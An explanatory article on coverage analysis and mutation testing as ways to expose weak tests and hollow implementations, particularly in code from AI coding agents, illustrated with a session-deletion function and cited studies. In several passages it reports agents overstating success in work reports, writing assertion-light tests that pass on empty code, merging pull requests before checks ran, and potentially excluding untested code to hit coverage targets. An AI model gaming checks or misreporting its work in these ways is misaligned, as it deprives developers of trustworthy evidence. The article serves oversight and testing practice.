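# Mutation testing and coverage analysis for exposing hollow implementations and weak tests

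## How a passing test suite can hide missing work

Coverage analysis and mutation testing evaluate a program's tests rather than the program itself. Programmers developed both methods for tests written by people, but developers now also use them on work done by coding agents. These are AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, that edit a code base, run commands and hand over finished changes. An agent often delivers tests with its code, and the tests usually pass. Whoever asked for the work must then decide whether it is complete.

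### Unit tests, assertions and oracles

Suppose a website stores a session for each visitor who logs in, recording who they are and when they last visited. Old sessions accumulate, so a developer asks a coding agent for a function (a named piece of code that other code can call) that deletes sessions inactive for more than 30 days, keeps any session a user has pinned, and returns the number deleted.

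The website Art of Unit Testing defines a unit test as automated code that invokes a unit of work, here the session function, and then checks a single assumption about how that unit behaves. A test might build a list of three sessions: one from two days ago, one from 45 days ago, and a pinned one that is also 45 days old. It then calls the function on the list and checks that the returned number is 1, because only the unpinned old session should be removed. This check is called an assertion. The test passes if the function returns 1 and fails if it returns anything else. A crash inside the function also fails the test, whatever the assertion checks.

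A test suite is a group of tests that run together. The Python documentation's *unittest* page uses the term for any collection of test cases or smaller suites. People often call a passing suite "green" because many tools print it in that color. Many teams have a server run the suite on every pull request, which is a set of code changes submitted for review before being merged into the product.

To arrive at the number 1 in that test, somebody read the request, noticed the rule about pinning and worked out that two of the three sessions should survive. The oracle is whatever decides whether observed behaviour is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of telling the desired behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be wrong, and points out that a human has to do this when there is no automatic oracle. In a unit test,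 the oracle is usually in the assertions. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) explains that a test without assertions still executes the code but never checks whether the output is correct.

Assertions also vary widely in how much they rule out. Asserting that the result equals 1 excludes every other number, while asserting only that it is a number catches hardly any mistake a programmer would plausibly make. A weak test runs the code but would still pass if the code did the wrong thing.

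A real website keeps its sessions in a database, and a test that needs a live database is slow and awkward to set up. Programmers therefore often use a mock, an object that stands in for a real component during a test. Mocks are common and often sensible, but the test no longer exercises whatever the mock has replaced. For example, a mock database might return "success" for every delete command and delete nothing, so the test would still pass if the function sent its command to the wrong table. In the worst case, a test replaces the code it is meant to check, so it passes even if that code is broken. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) uses the phrase "perpetually green" for tests that keep passing however the program's logic changes, and lists the causes as missing assertions and mocks that no longer match the real component.

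### Why "all tests pass" reads as "the work is done"

The habit of trusting a passing test suite is older than coding agents, and it began as a good one. In *Self Testing Code*, Fowler (2014) describes programmers who can run the whole suite with one command and, if it passes, be confident that the code has no substantial defects. They don't consider a piece of work done until its tests exist and pass. But Fowler is talking about comprehensive tests, written by a team that thinks about code and tests together. A passing run justifies confidence only because of the care that went into the suite.

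Developers may also rely on an agent's passing tests to save effort. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they often treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. One developer's reason was that test results are easier to review than code, which is hard to dispute because reading unfamiliar code is slow and each round of corrections means reading it again. Several developers added that this shortcut is only as good as the tests. One was ready to stop looking at the source code altogether, but only under two demanding conditions: humans take full responsibility for the test cases, and the specification captures exactly what the product's designers want.

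Delegated work often lacks independent tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, observe that developers rarely write a test suite before they prompt an AI tool, so the tests come with the code. Tests from the same source as the code are not independent evidence that it works. The developer has to check both the code and whether the tests capture what the request meant.

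The agent's own working loop weakens the signal further. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for users of Claude Code, explains that the agent stops when the work looks done, and advises users to supply a check that gives a pass or a fail. The agent then does the work, runs the check, reads the result and repeats until the check passes. OpenAI's *o3 o4 mini codex system card addendum* likewise describes an agent that runs tests again and again until they pass. This is sound advice, and an agent with a good check to run will surely do better than one without. But consider what it means for the person at the other end. If the agent keeps going until the suite is green, then most of the work that reaches the developer will come with a green suite, including work with a piece missing that no test touches. (Anthropic's guide also recommends a separate reviewer, so that the agent doing the work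 is not the one grading it.)

A coding agent's report can correctly state that all tests pass even though the job is unfinished. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow an agent's individual actions, so its final report is often their main account of what happened. Of 435 such reports from real sessions, 162 contained at least one claim that was false or that the agent's own records did not support. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted when challenged, the most common fault was overstated success, and some of those claims came with real edits and passing checks.

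Not every developer relies on passing tests to judge an agent's work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and only 38% reported relying on automated tests or similar automatic checks when they reviewed an agent's code. More (63%) compared the output with the requirements, which is the right approach. Still, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the amount of code agents produce, which makes it tempting to rely on the test suite. And 41% said they often encountered agents that claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken.

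### What the agent delivers

Back to the sessions. Each session object holds a time, `last_seen`, and a true-or-false mark, `pinned`, which is false unless someone sets it. The agent hands over this function, in the programming language Python:

```python
def delete_stale_sessions(sessions, now):
    removed = 0
    for session in list(sessions):
        if now - session.last_seen > timedelta(days=30):
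            sessions.remove(session)
            removed += 1
    return removed
```

The function starts a counter at zero and goes through a copy of the list, so that removing items does not disturb the loop. When a session is more than 30 days old, the function removes it from the original list and adds one to the counter. At the end it returns the count. It is tidy code, and two of the three requirements are there. The agent also hands over one test:

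```python
def test_delete_stale_sessions():
    now = datetime(2026, 12, 1)
    sessions = [
        Session(last_seen=now - timedelta(days=45)),
        Session(last_seen=now - timedelta(days=2)),
    ]
    result = delete_stale_sessions(sessions, now)
    assert result is not None
```

The test builds one old session and one recent one, calls the function, and asserts that the result is not `None`, Python's marker for "no value". The function returns 1, so the test passes. The agent can now truthfully report that it has implemented session deletion and that all tests pass.

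To see how little that pass is worth, throw away the body of the function and put a single line in its place:

```python
def delete_stale_sessions(sessions, now):
    return 0
```

This version never checks or deletes a session, but the test still passes because 0 is not `None`. It would also pass with `return -7` or `return "Tuesday"`. A completely empty body would fail, because a Python function that finishes without returning anything gives back `None`. Banik and colleagues classify checks like this one, which establish only that a value exists, as weak oracles.

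The list contains one old session and one recent one, so the test could easily assert that `result` equals 1 and that only the recent session remains. Either assertion would fail on `return 0`, but the test would still miss that the agent forgot about pinning, because the list contains no pinned session.

### Four kinds of omission

"The tests pass but something is missing" covers several different situations, and a developer has to look in a different place for each.

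Some code never runs during the tests. Suppose the agent had left the 45-day-old session out of its test and kept only the recent one. The loop and the age comparison would still run, but the two lines that remove a session and count it would not. The function would return 0 and the test would pass, almost regardless of what those two lines contained. Python looks up names only when it reaches them, so even a misspelt variable there would go unnoticed until the first old session turned up on the live website.

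This happens on a larger scale too. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes telling an agent to write tests for every new behaviour and ending up with 154 tests, none of which covered the application's core flow. The agent had also found a way to merge the project's pull requests before the automatic test runs had registered, so they went through with no failures because no checks had run yet.

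Other code runs without any test checking what it does. The function as delivered is an example. With both sessions in the list, the test executes every line and the old session is removed. But no assertion checks the list afterwards, and the one that checks the count accepts any value. If the 30 were changed to a 3, the website would log people out after three days away, and the suite would still pass. Unlike code that never runs, this code would fail the test if it crashed, but not if it produced a wrong result.

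The function may also be a hollow implementation, meaning code that has the requested name and shape but either doesn't do the requested work or isn't used anywhere in the product. If the agent had originally delivered `return 0`, the function would be empty but still have the right name, inputs and return type, and a developer skimming the list of changed files would see a new function with a new test beside it. Unused code is harder to spot because the code itself can be flawless. For example, the loop could be correct, including the pinning, and have strict tests, but no scheduled job or other product code might ever call it. The tests would pass because they call the function directly, while old sessions would keep accumulating.

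Finally, the request may include behaviour that no code implements. In the example this is pinning, and the word "pinned" appears nowhere in the agent's function or its test. A user who pins a session and goes away for six weeks will come back to find it gone. Every line of the delivered code does something sensible, so reading it doesn't reveal the gap. The three-session test from earlier would fail, because the function would return 2 where the assertion expects 1, but only someone who went back to the request would think of writing that test.

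*All tests pass is a warning not a clearance* (2026), a developer's account of reviewing an agent's change to three similar services, describes a real omission of this sort. Each service was supposed to time its calls to an outside system and write the result to a database. All 1,297 tests passed. In the third service, the code calculated the time and assigned it to the object that represents a database row, but the agent had not defined a column to hold it or written the migration, the script that adds the column to an existing database. The tests built a fresh database each time from the program's own definitions, so the column was missing from both and the tests found no mismatch. No test wrote the new value to the database. The reviewer found the gap by reading the table's definition.

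These kinds can occur together, as in the small example, where the test suite passes despite a loop that no assertion properly checks and a pinning rule that nobody wrote. Coverage analysis measures whether a suite runs the code, while mutation testing checks whether at least one test fails when someone plants a small fault in the code or deletes part of it.

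## Coverage: finding code that no test ran

A coverage tool lists the lines that no test ran. If the agent's test for the session function had contained only the recent session, the tool would have listed the two lines that remove a session and count it. This is usually the easiest check of a test suite, since it needs only one ordinary run of the tests and no extra thought about what the code should do.

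### How a coverage tool works

The coverage tool first sets up a way to observe the program as it runs, called instrumentation. JaCoCo, a common tool for Java, inserts small recording instructions into the compiled program as it loads. Python tools usually configure the interpreter, the program that executes Python code, to report each line it reaches. Neither method changes the source code.

The tests then run as usual, and the tool records each line the first time it runs. The tool doesn't record whether the line computed the right value, or whether any assertion later checked that value.

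Afterwards, the tool compares the lines it recorded with a list of every executable line, which excludes blank lines and comments. Its report typically gives a percentage for each file and shows the source code with the unexecuted lines in red. The red lines are more useful than the percentages for finding omissions, and nobody can work them out from totals alone. GitHub's documentation for automatic coverage setup says that its agent won't reconstruct a detailed report from one that contains only aggregate counts.

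If a coverage tool measures only the files that the tests load, it leaves a new file that no test loads out of the report instead of listing it at 0%, so a reviewer can miss it. Giving the tool the whole source directory fixes this.

### Line, branch and diff coverage

The simplest measure counts lines:

line coverage = executable lines that ran ÷ all executable lines

The body of the session function has six executable lines. If the list contains only a recent session, four of them run, so line coverage is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. The test the agent delivered has two sessions in the list, so all six lines run and coverage is 100%.

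Branch coverage counts the directions that execution can take at each decision:

branch coverage = branch outcomes that occurred ÷ all possible branch outcomes

The session function has four possible branch outcomes, because the loop can repeat or finish and the age comparison can be true or false. If the test list held a single session, and it was old, every line would run and line coverage would be 100%. But the comparison would never be false, so branch coverage would be 75%. The uncovered branch shows that no test gave the function a session it should keep, so a faulty comparison that deleted every session would still pass.

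Neither measure helps much in judging one pull request when calculated over the whole project. Suppose the tests run 8,000 of a project's 10,000 executable lines, so coverage is 80.0%. If an agent adds 40 executable lines and the tests run 26 of them, coverage falls to 79.9%. If the tests run none of the new lines, it falls to 79.7%, and few people would notice the difference on a dashboard.

Diff coverage solves this by counting only the lines that the change adds:

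diff coverage = added executable lines that ran ÷ all added executable lines

In this example, 26 of the 40 added lines ran, or 65%, which leaves 14 to inspect. If a change spans several files, the usual method is to add up the lines before dividing. Suppose one file gained 30 lines, of which 24 ran, and another gained 10, of which 2 ran. The total is still 26 out of 40. Averaging the two files' percentages (80% and 20%) would give 50%, because the small file would count as much as the large one.

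The count should also leave out the test files. Test code nearly always runs when the tests run, so 60 lines of new tests would raise the example to 86 out of 100 without running any more of the product's code.

Good overall coverage does not guarantee that the next change will be well tested. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research by Bailey and Cadar, who followed nine mature projects over a decade and found that overall coverage rose while many individual changes remained poorly tested. These were established projects, so the problem did not begin with coding agents.

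### Separating the agent's tests from the existing ones

A diff coverage of 65% could come entirely from tests that existed before the agent's change. To find out, a developer can keep the agent's changes to the product code, undo its changes to the test files, and run the suite again. If the tests now run 20 of the 40 added lines, the older tests account for 50% and the agent's tests raised diff coverage by 15 percentage points.

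Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) used this method on a large scale in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*. The product code is identical in both runs, so the difference must come from the test changes or from tests that behave differently from run to run.

The agent's tests can still be useful when the gain is zero. They may run the same lines as the older tests but check the results more carefully, which coverage doesn't measure. The gain can be negative if the agent deleted or rewrote a test that used to reach the new code.

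### Coverage in agents' pull requests

Dipongkor and colleagues started with 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of the 4,387 that changed product code, 49.6% also changed tests. The researchers then measured coverage for merged pull requests in repositories with at least ten agent pull requests. They could build and measure 10 of the 14 such Java repositories and 34 of the 55 Python ones, which gave results for 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests.

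Without the agents' own test changes, the existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed executable lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines.

Some of the contrast may come from project age and the type of pull request rather than the language. The median Java project in the coverage analysis was more than eleven years old and the median Python project about three, so the Java projects had had far longer to accumulate tests. Many of the Java pull requests were also mainly documentation, while the largest group in Python added features, and tests written before a feature existed can't be expected to reach its code.

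Among the pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests raised average diff coverage from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But coverage rose in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests (23 of 64) and 22.5% of the Python ones (136 of 605).

The Java figure is better than it sounds because many pull requests had no room to improve. Dipongkor and colleagues report that existing tests already ran every changed line in 42.2% of cases, which matches 27 of the 64 pull requests. If that reading is right, the agents' tests raised coverage in 23 of the other 37, or 62%. For new features in Java, coverage rose from 39.7% to 87.0%, though on only 17 pull requests.

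The ceiling explains less in Python, where only 8% had already reached it. There, 74.8% of the pull requests without a gain added new tests, but those tests didn't reach any more of the lines the agent had changed. A reviewer who sees new code and new tests together would naturally assume that the tests run the code, and here that assumption was often wrong.

Dipongkor and colleagues also sorted the added lines by what they do. The table gives the share of each kind that no test ran:

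| Kind of line | Java: lines added | Java: not run | Python: lines added | Python: not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | 308 | 13.3% | 3,094 | 62.5% |
| Assignment | 671 | 16.1% | 9,472 | 63.1% |
| Method call | 403 | 36.7% | 4,516 | 73.6% |
| Return | 367 | 39.8% | 2,189 | 71.4% |
| Throw (signal an error) | 80 | 67.5% | 536 | 82.3% |
| Try-catch (handle an error) | 43 | 86.0% | 1,356 | 81.0% |

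Error handling has the worst coverage in Java and nearly the worst in Python, because a test reaches such code only by making something go wrong, for example by having a mock database reject a delete command. The 86.0% for try-catch in Java is based on just 43 lines, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The Python sample is much larger, but the contrast is weaker because the tests missed most lines of every kind.

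The import lines in the same data may explain why Python did so badly. Tests never ran 58.4% of the import lines that agents added. An import normally sits at the top of a file and runs as soon as anything loads that file, so a missed import usually means that the tests never loaded the file. Similarly, existing tests ran none of the changed lines in 54.2% of the changed Python files. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from whole files that the tests never loaded, rather than from untested parts of files that they did load.

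Such a file could be a hollow implementation that nothing uses, a useful script that developers run by hand, or part of a project whose tests didn't fully work on the researchers' machines. Dipongkor and colleagues leave open why the gains are missing.

The repositories that failed to build have no coverage result, which is different from a result of zero. GitHub's documentation lists ordinary reasons a project's build may fail elsewhere, such as private package registries, proprietary development kits and missing system software. Leaving these repositories out may still distort the Java results, because the 10 that did build had a median of 29,000 lines of code, against 102,000 for the Java projects overall.

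### Do people cover their changes any better?

Dipongkor and colleagues had no human pull requests to compare with, so they couldn't tell whether agents are worse than people. To investigate that, Milanese and colleagues collected 114,134 pull requests, merged between January 2025 and April 2026, from 391 Java repositories. Each repository had at least ten pull requests with traces of a coding agent, such as branch names or co-author lines, and at least ten without. The pull requests without traces probably include some undetected AI use.

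Measuring coverage required building each project and running its tests before and after every pull request. This worked for 3,619 pull requests that all changed test code, from 95 repositories. The statistical model gave each repository its own baseline, so it compared agent-supported and human pull requests from the same project, and it adjusted for the size of each change.

The study detected no difference between agent-supported and human pull requests in how well tests covered changes to product code. In a typical repository, tests ran 51.3% of the new product lines in agent-supported pull requests and 48.1% in human ones. The data are consistent with anything from a disadvantage of about 3 percentage points for agents to an advantage of about 9. Even in human pull requests that changed the tests, about half of the new product lines never ran.

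The one significant difference was in pull requests that changed only tests. In these, the agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they touched (a class is a unit of Java code that groups data with functions), compared with 55.6% for people's tests. Only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups, and Milanese and colleagues say a larger sample should confirm the result. They also excluded pull requests that changed product code but no tests, so the study doesn't show which group leaves more code untested overall.

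Milanese and colleagues also report a result that looks more favourable to agents than those of Dipongkor and colleagues. They recorded coverage separately for each test and found that the tests in agent-supported pull requests ran 77.4% of the new lines that any test ran. But this count includes lines that older tests also ran. In the 40-line example, the agent's tests might run 22 of the 26 executed lines (85%) while adding only 6 to the 20 that older tests already ran.

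### Why pooled comparisons can mislead

Comparing within each repository matters because agents aren't spread evenly across projects. Suppose there are two projects, and every pull request adds the same number of lines. In the well-tested project, people submit 100 pull requests with 80% diff coverage and agents submit 10 with 90%. In the poorly tested project, people submit 10 with 20% and agents submit 100 with 30%. Agents have 10 points higher coverage in both projects. But across all the pull requests, people average 75% and agents 35%, because most of the agents' work was in the poorly tested project.

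The model of Milanese and colleagues estimates that, within a typical repository and for changes of the same size, 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests changed test code, against 45.8% of human ones. Pooling the data across repositories hid most of this difference, giving 60.1% and 59.4%, because the agent-supported pull requests came disproportionately from projects that test less.

A pooled figure correctly describes the average agent pull request across the sample, including the effect of where people choose to use agents. The within-repository figure is more useful to a team that has a code base and wants to know what will change if an agent does more of the work.

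Two smaller comparisons reached somewhat different results. According to Milanese and colleagues, Alves and Teixeira's *Test Coverage of Code Changes in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Mining Software Repositories conference, MSR 2026) found higher diff coverage in Python pull requests written only by AI than in human ones. Alves and Teixeira drew both groups from the same repositories but pooled the repositories for the statistical tests, so an uneven mix of projects could have influenced the result.

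Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with AI Agents*, measured coverage before and after 531 commits (saved sets of changes) that added tests to three TypeScript projects. In liam, statement coverage rose by an average of 0.072 percentage points after AI commits and fell by 0.090 after human ones. AI commits also did better in appkit. In helper, statement coverage stayed flat for both, while human commits raised branch coverage by 0.213 points and AI commits by 0.006. Yoshimoto and colleagues conclude that AI improves coverage about as much as people do, or more. That is a lot to infer from 59 AI commits, especially since the study measured whole-project coverage, which a single commit barely changes. The mixed results are consistent with those of Milanese and colleagues, who also found that the direction of the coverage difference varied between projects.

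### What an uncovered line proves

If coverage was recorded correctly, an uncovered line is one that no test in that run executed, so no test could have failed because of what the line does.

A line that no test ran may still be correct, and it may not need a test. Some code is unreachable, such as a final "otherwise" branch for a case that earlier checks have ruled out. A tool may generate other code from a description of a database, and a team may reasonably prefer to test the tool. Some code runs only in production, because it connects to a real payment provider or starts the live server. Coverage tools can also report lines as unexecuted when they did run. This can happen when a test launches the program as a separate process and the tool monitors only the first process.

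Teams often exclude such code from the count, and many tools let a programmer do this with a comment beside the line. The exclusions are worth reading when an agent has edited them, because an agent told to reach 90% coverage can get there by excluding untested code instead of writing tests.

The pattern of uncovered lines usually reveals more about missing work than their number does. If the 14 lines in the example are scattered across error handlers, the test suite probably lacks tests for failures. If they form one complete function, nothing in the test run called that function, and the next question is whether anything in the product calls it.

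*Change And Cover* (Zhou, 2026) presents a system in which a language model writes tests for the lines a pull request leaves uncovered, using the project's existing tests as context. The system covers these lines while the developer still remembers the change. Human reviewers rated the tests 4.53 out of 5 on whether they were worth adding. Someone still has to check that the expected values come from what the code was supposed to do, since a test that copies the code's current output would cover the line and preserve any mistake in it.

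### Why full coverage proves little

The agent's session test achieves 100% line and branch coverage, but it asserts only that the result is not `None`. If the function's body were replaced with `return 0`, coverage would still be 100%, because the test would run the one remaining line. A hollow implementation is easy to cover because it has so little code, and a forgotten pinning rule doesn't lower the score because coverage doesn't count missing lines.

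That case is made up, but Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, used five large, real Java programs to test whether suites that run more code also catch more faults. They drew random smaller suites of 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on from each program's own tests, with 1,000 suites of each size and 31,000 in total. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of small planted faults it detected.

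Inozemtseva and Holmes used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ranking of test suites by coverage matched their ranking by faults caught. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Across suites of all sizes, the agreement was strong, between 0.79 and 0.95 depending on the program and the type of coverage. But larger suites naturally run more code and catch more faults. When they compared only suites with the same number of tests, the agreement typically dropped to low or moderate.

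Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured the share of faults each suite caught in the code it ran, which is closer to the concern about weak tests. Among suites of the same size, this share generally correlated only weakly with coverage. In one program, the database system HSQLDB, the correlation was negative (−0.35) even when suites of all sizes were pooled, so suites that ran more code tended to catch a smaller share of the faults in it. Stricter kinds of coverage, including branch coverage, predicted little more than line-level coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but is a poor target.

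Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) challenge part of this in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*. They argue that comparing suites of a fixed size is a mistake, because the number of tests and the coverage they achieve are so closely linked that holding one constant necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. Developers also don't build real suites by picking 30 tests at random; they write a test because they have added a feature or found a bug. Holmes is a co-author of the paper. Gopinath's own 2014 study of 250 Java projects had found a strong correlation between coverage and the detection of planted faults.

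The criticism seems right, so the 2014 result doesn't show that coverage is nearly useless as a general indicator. A suite that runs 80% of a program will probably catch more than one that runs 20%. But the practical warning still holds, because it never depended on holding suite size constant. You can't tell from a correlation across thousands of suites whether a particular test checks the line it runs.

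These correlations come largely from tests that people wrote, usually to check some behaviour. They may not hold when an agent is told to raise coverage, since it can do so by calling functions and asserting almost nothing. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested the mutation score as a possible substitute for coverage, since a suite can raise that score only by failing when the code has changed.

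## Mutation testing: planting faults to see whether tests notice

Mutation testing plants a small fault in a program, such as `>=` where the code had `>`, and runs the tests again. If at least one test fails, the suite can detect that fault. If they all pass, the suite would miss the same fault in the real code. A tool repeats this with hundreds or thousands of faults, one at a time, so the method takes far more computing than coverage analysis.

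### The procedure

The tool starts by running the suite on the unchanged code. Every test has to pass, because otherwise a later failure might not be caused by the planted fault.

It then generates mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate change each. The changes come from mutation operators, fixed rules for rewriting any code that fits a pattern. Four common operators would change the session function like this:

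| Operator | Original code | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Changed comparison | `> timedelta(days=30)` | `>= timedelta(days=30)` |
| Changed arithmetic | `removed += 1` | `removed -= 1` |
| Altered constant | `days=30` | `days=31` |
| Removed call | `sessions.remove(session)` | line deleted |

Tools vary widely in how many mutation operators they apply. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's internal system, which uses five operators across ten languages. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (Gay and Salahirad) reports using 31 on Java code alone. Some tools also remove a function's whole body.

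A language model can write the mutants instead. kqr (2026), in *Killed any mutants lately?*, asks a model for simple edits that would make the code wrong, preferably ones that look like plausible mistakes. This works even in languages that have no mutation tool, and for web page templates and database queries. kqr tells the model not to read the tests, so that they don't bias its choices. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) does the opposite, showing the model the tests and having it look for faults they miss. Mutants made that way may be better at finding gaps, but their score wouldn't be comparable with one from fixed operators, because the model chose the faults with those tests in mind.

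Next, the tool runs the tests on each mutant in turn and restores the original code afterwards. It can skip any test that doesn't reach the changed line, since a change that a test never executes can't alter its result. According to the documentation of Stryker, a widely used mutation tool, this saves time without affecting the score.

The tool then labels each mutant. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails and survives if every test passes. "No coverage" means no test reached the changed line, which a coverage report would also show. A change can make a loop endless, so the tool stops any run that takes far too long and labels the mutant as timed out. Other changes produce code that won't build, so those mutants provide no information about the tests.

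Tests can kill some mutants of a line of code and miss others. In an example from Stryker, the original line is `return user.age >= 18`. The tests kill the mutant that replaces `>=` with `>`, so they must include a user who is exactly 18. But the mutant `return true`, which accepts users of any age, survives, so evidently no test checks that the program rejects someone under 18. A coverage report would only have marked the line as executed.

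### Calculating the mutation score

The mutation score summarises the labels in one number:

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ all mutants counted

Mutation scores differ in which mutants they count. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of killed mutants by the number generated. The formula in Stryker's *Frequently Asked Questions* leaves out mutants that cause errors and counts timeouts as kills. *Reading mutation results and strengthening tests*, a guide to muttest, a tool for the R programming language, counts errors as kills and leaves out mutants that no test reaches.

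Suppose a tool generates 100 mutants. The tests kill 60 and let 20 survive, no test reaches another 15, and the last 5 cause errors. The three formulas give:

| Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 60 ÷ 100 | 60.0% |
| Stryker | 60 ÷ 95 | 63.2% |
| muttest | 65 ÷ 85 | 76.5% |

How a tool scores uncovered mutants matters most when judging an agent's work. If the agent adds a large function that no test calls, all of the function's mutants are uncovered, so they lower Stryker's score but leave muttest's unchanged. Reviewers need to read a score that excludes uncovered code alongside diff coverage.

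A score of 100% is often impossible because some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. Every real code base that kqr has tried scored below roughly 40%. If that is typical, most projects score far below the highest score they could reach.

### The chain from fault to failed assertion

For an assertion to catch a mutant, four things have to happen in order:

1. The test reaches the changed code.
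2. The change makes the program's state wrong, for example by giving a variable the wrong value.
3. The wrong state reaches an output, such as a returned number or a modified list.
4. An assertion looks at that output and rejects it.

*Foundations of mutation analysis* (2014) distinguishes a fault, which is a problem in the program's text, from an error, which is an incorrect state while the program runs, and a failure, which is a detectable deviation in its behaviour. A fault may not cause an error, an error may not cause a failure, and a failure can go unnoticed if no assertion checks the affected behaviour. Coverage analysis shows only that a test reached the code.

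A crash bypasses the last steps and fails the test directly.

### Mutating the session function

The agent's own test, with its 45-day-old and two-day-old sessions, had full coverage but asserted only that the result is not `None`. Here is how it does against five mutants:

| Change | Result | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
| `now - session.last_seen` becomes `now + session.last_seen` | Killed | |
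| `>` becomes `>=` | Survived | State stays correct |
| `list(sessions)` becomes `sessions` | Survived | Wrong state reaches no output |
| `sessions.remove(session)` deleted | Survived | No assertion looks at the list |
| `removed += 1` becomes `removed -= 1` | Survived | The assertion accepts the wrong number |

Python can't add two dates, so the mutant with the plus sign crashes and the test fails. The mutant counts as killed even though the test's assertion didn't detect the fault.

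With `>=`, the test runs the changed comparison, but 45 days is still over the limit and two days is still under it. Only a session exactly 30 days old would give a different result.

Removing the call to `list` makes the loop iterate over the same list it is deleting from. When the function removes the old session, the recent one moves into first place. The loop then goes on to second place, finds nothing there and ends without checking the recent session's age. That session happened to be one to keep, so the count and the list are still correct.

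The other two surviving mutants produce plainly wrong results. Without the call to `remove`, the function returns 1 but leaves the old session in the list, and no assertion checks that it is gone. With `-=`, the function returns −1, which passes the check that the result is not `None`.

The tests killed one mutant out of five, for a score of 20%. Two better assertions, that the result is 1 and that only the recent session remains, would kill the last two mutants in the table and raise the score to 60%. The remaining two need different input, because no assertion can detect a fault that leaves every output correct. The test therefore needs a session exactly at the limit and a second old session directly after the first:

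```python
def test_delete_stale_sessions():
    now = datetime(2026, 12, 1)
    ages = [45, 60, 30, 2]
    sessions = [Session(last_seen=now - timedelta(days=d)) for d in ages]
    expected = sessions[2:]
    result = delete_stale_sessions(sessions, now)
    assert result == 2
    assert sessions == expected
```

The list now holds sessions that are 45, 60, 30 and 2 days old, and the test checks that the function deletes the first two. The 30-day session should stay because the request was to delete sessions "more than 30 days" old. The `>=` mutant deletes it and returns 3. The mutant without `list` skips the 60-day session and returns 1. The test now kills all five mutants.

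That 100% covers only five mutants. The altered constant from the earlier table, 31 instead of 30, would still survive, because none of the four sessions is more than 30 and at most 31 days old. Whether a developer finds out depends on which mutants the tool generates. One operator that Gay and Salahirad used would produce this mutant, since its replacements include adding one to a constant, but a tool that only replaces constants with 0 would miss it. The function also still ignores pinning. Mutation operators change existing code, so they can't produce a mutant of the missing pinning code.

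### Full coverage with a mutation score of 4%

Tests can reach full coverage and still have a very low mutation score. Wang and colleagues report an example in their work on MutGen, a system that gives mutation results to a language model so that it can write better tests. For comparison, they also prompted the model simply to write tests with high line and branch coverage. They used Llama 3.3, which is much older than the models behind today's coding agents. For one small Java program, id_81 in the HumanEval-Java benchmark, the resulting tests reached 100% line and branch coverage, but their mutation score was 4%, which is what one kill among 25 mutants would give.

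Full coverage means the tests reached the code behind practically every mutant, so the other 96% must have gone undetected because either the inputs didn't bring out the fault or no assertion rejected the result.

Another program in the same benchmark, which checks whether a date is valid, illustrates the problem with inputs. For months with 30 days, it rejects any day that satisfies `day < 1` or `day > 30`. One mutant changes `day < 1` to `day <= 1`, so it wrongly rejects the first of the month. The model tended to test an obviously invalid day, such as 0, and ordinary days from 2 upwards. Both versions reject day 0 and accept day 2, so those tests pass on the mutant. A test that April 1 is valid would kill the mutant. With the ordinary prompt, the tests for this program scored 53%.

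The 4% is far from typical. Across 104 programs from HumanEval-Java, the model's tests averaged 96.2% line coverage and a mutation score of 77.9%. On 100 harder programs from the puzzle site LeetCode, the averages were 96.3% and 69.9%. EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests with the highest possible coverage, averaged higher coverage on the LeetCode programs (99.0%) but a lower mutation score (58.9%). These averages are probably somewhat too low, because Wang and colleagues dropped every program on which both EvoSuite and MutGen had scored 100%. Even so, tests with line coverage in the high nineties could still miss about a third of the planted faults.

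*Mutation testing for the agentic era*, a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that mutation testing uncovered a high-severity vulnerability in the financial protocol Arkis that coverage had missed and that would have let attackers drain funds. Trail of Bits makes mutation testing tools, and the post, which announces two new ones, mentions the case in a single sentence, so it is a useful illustration but weak evidence of how often this happens. A surviving mutant only marks code whose behaviour no test checks, and somebody still has to read that code to identify a vulnerability.

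### Why small faults might stand in for real ones

A product containing `now + session.last_seen` would crash on its first run, so nobody would ship it. One could reasonably ask why it matters whether tests catch artificial faults like this one.

The usual justification for planting small faults goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) and rests on two assumptions. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers make small mistakes, so a faulty program is nearly correct. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests that catch simple faults are sensitive enough to catch complex ones too.

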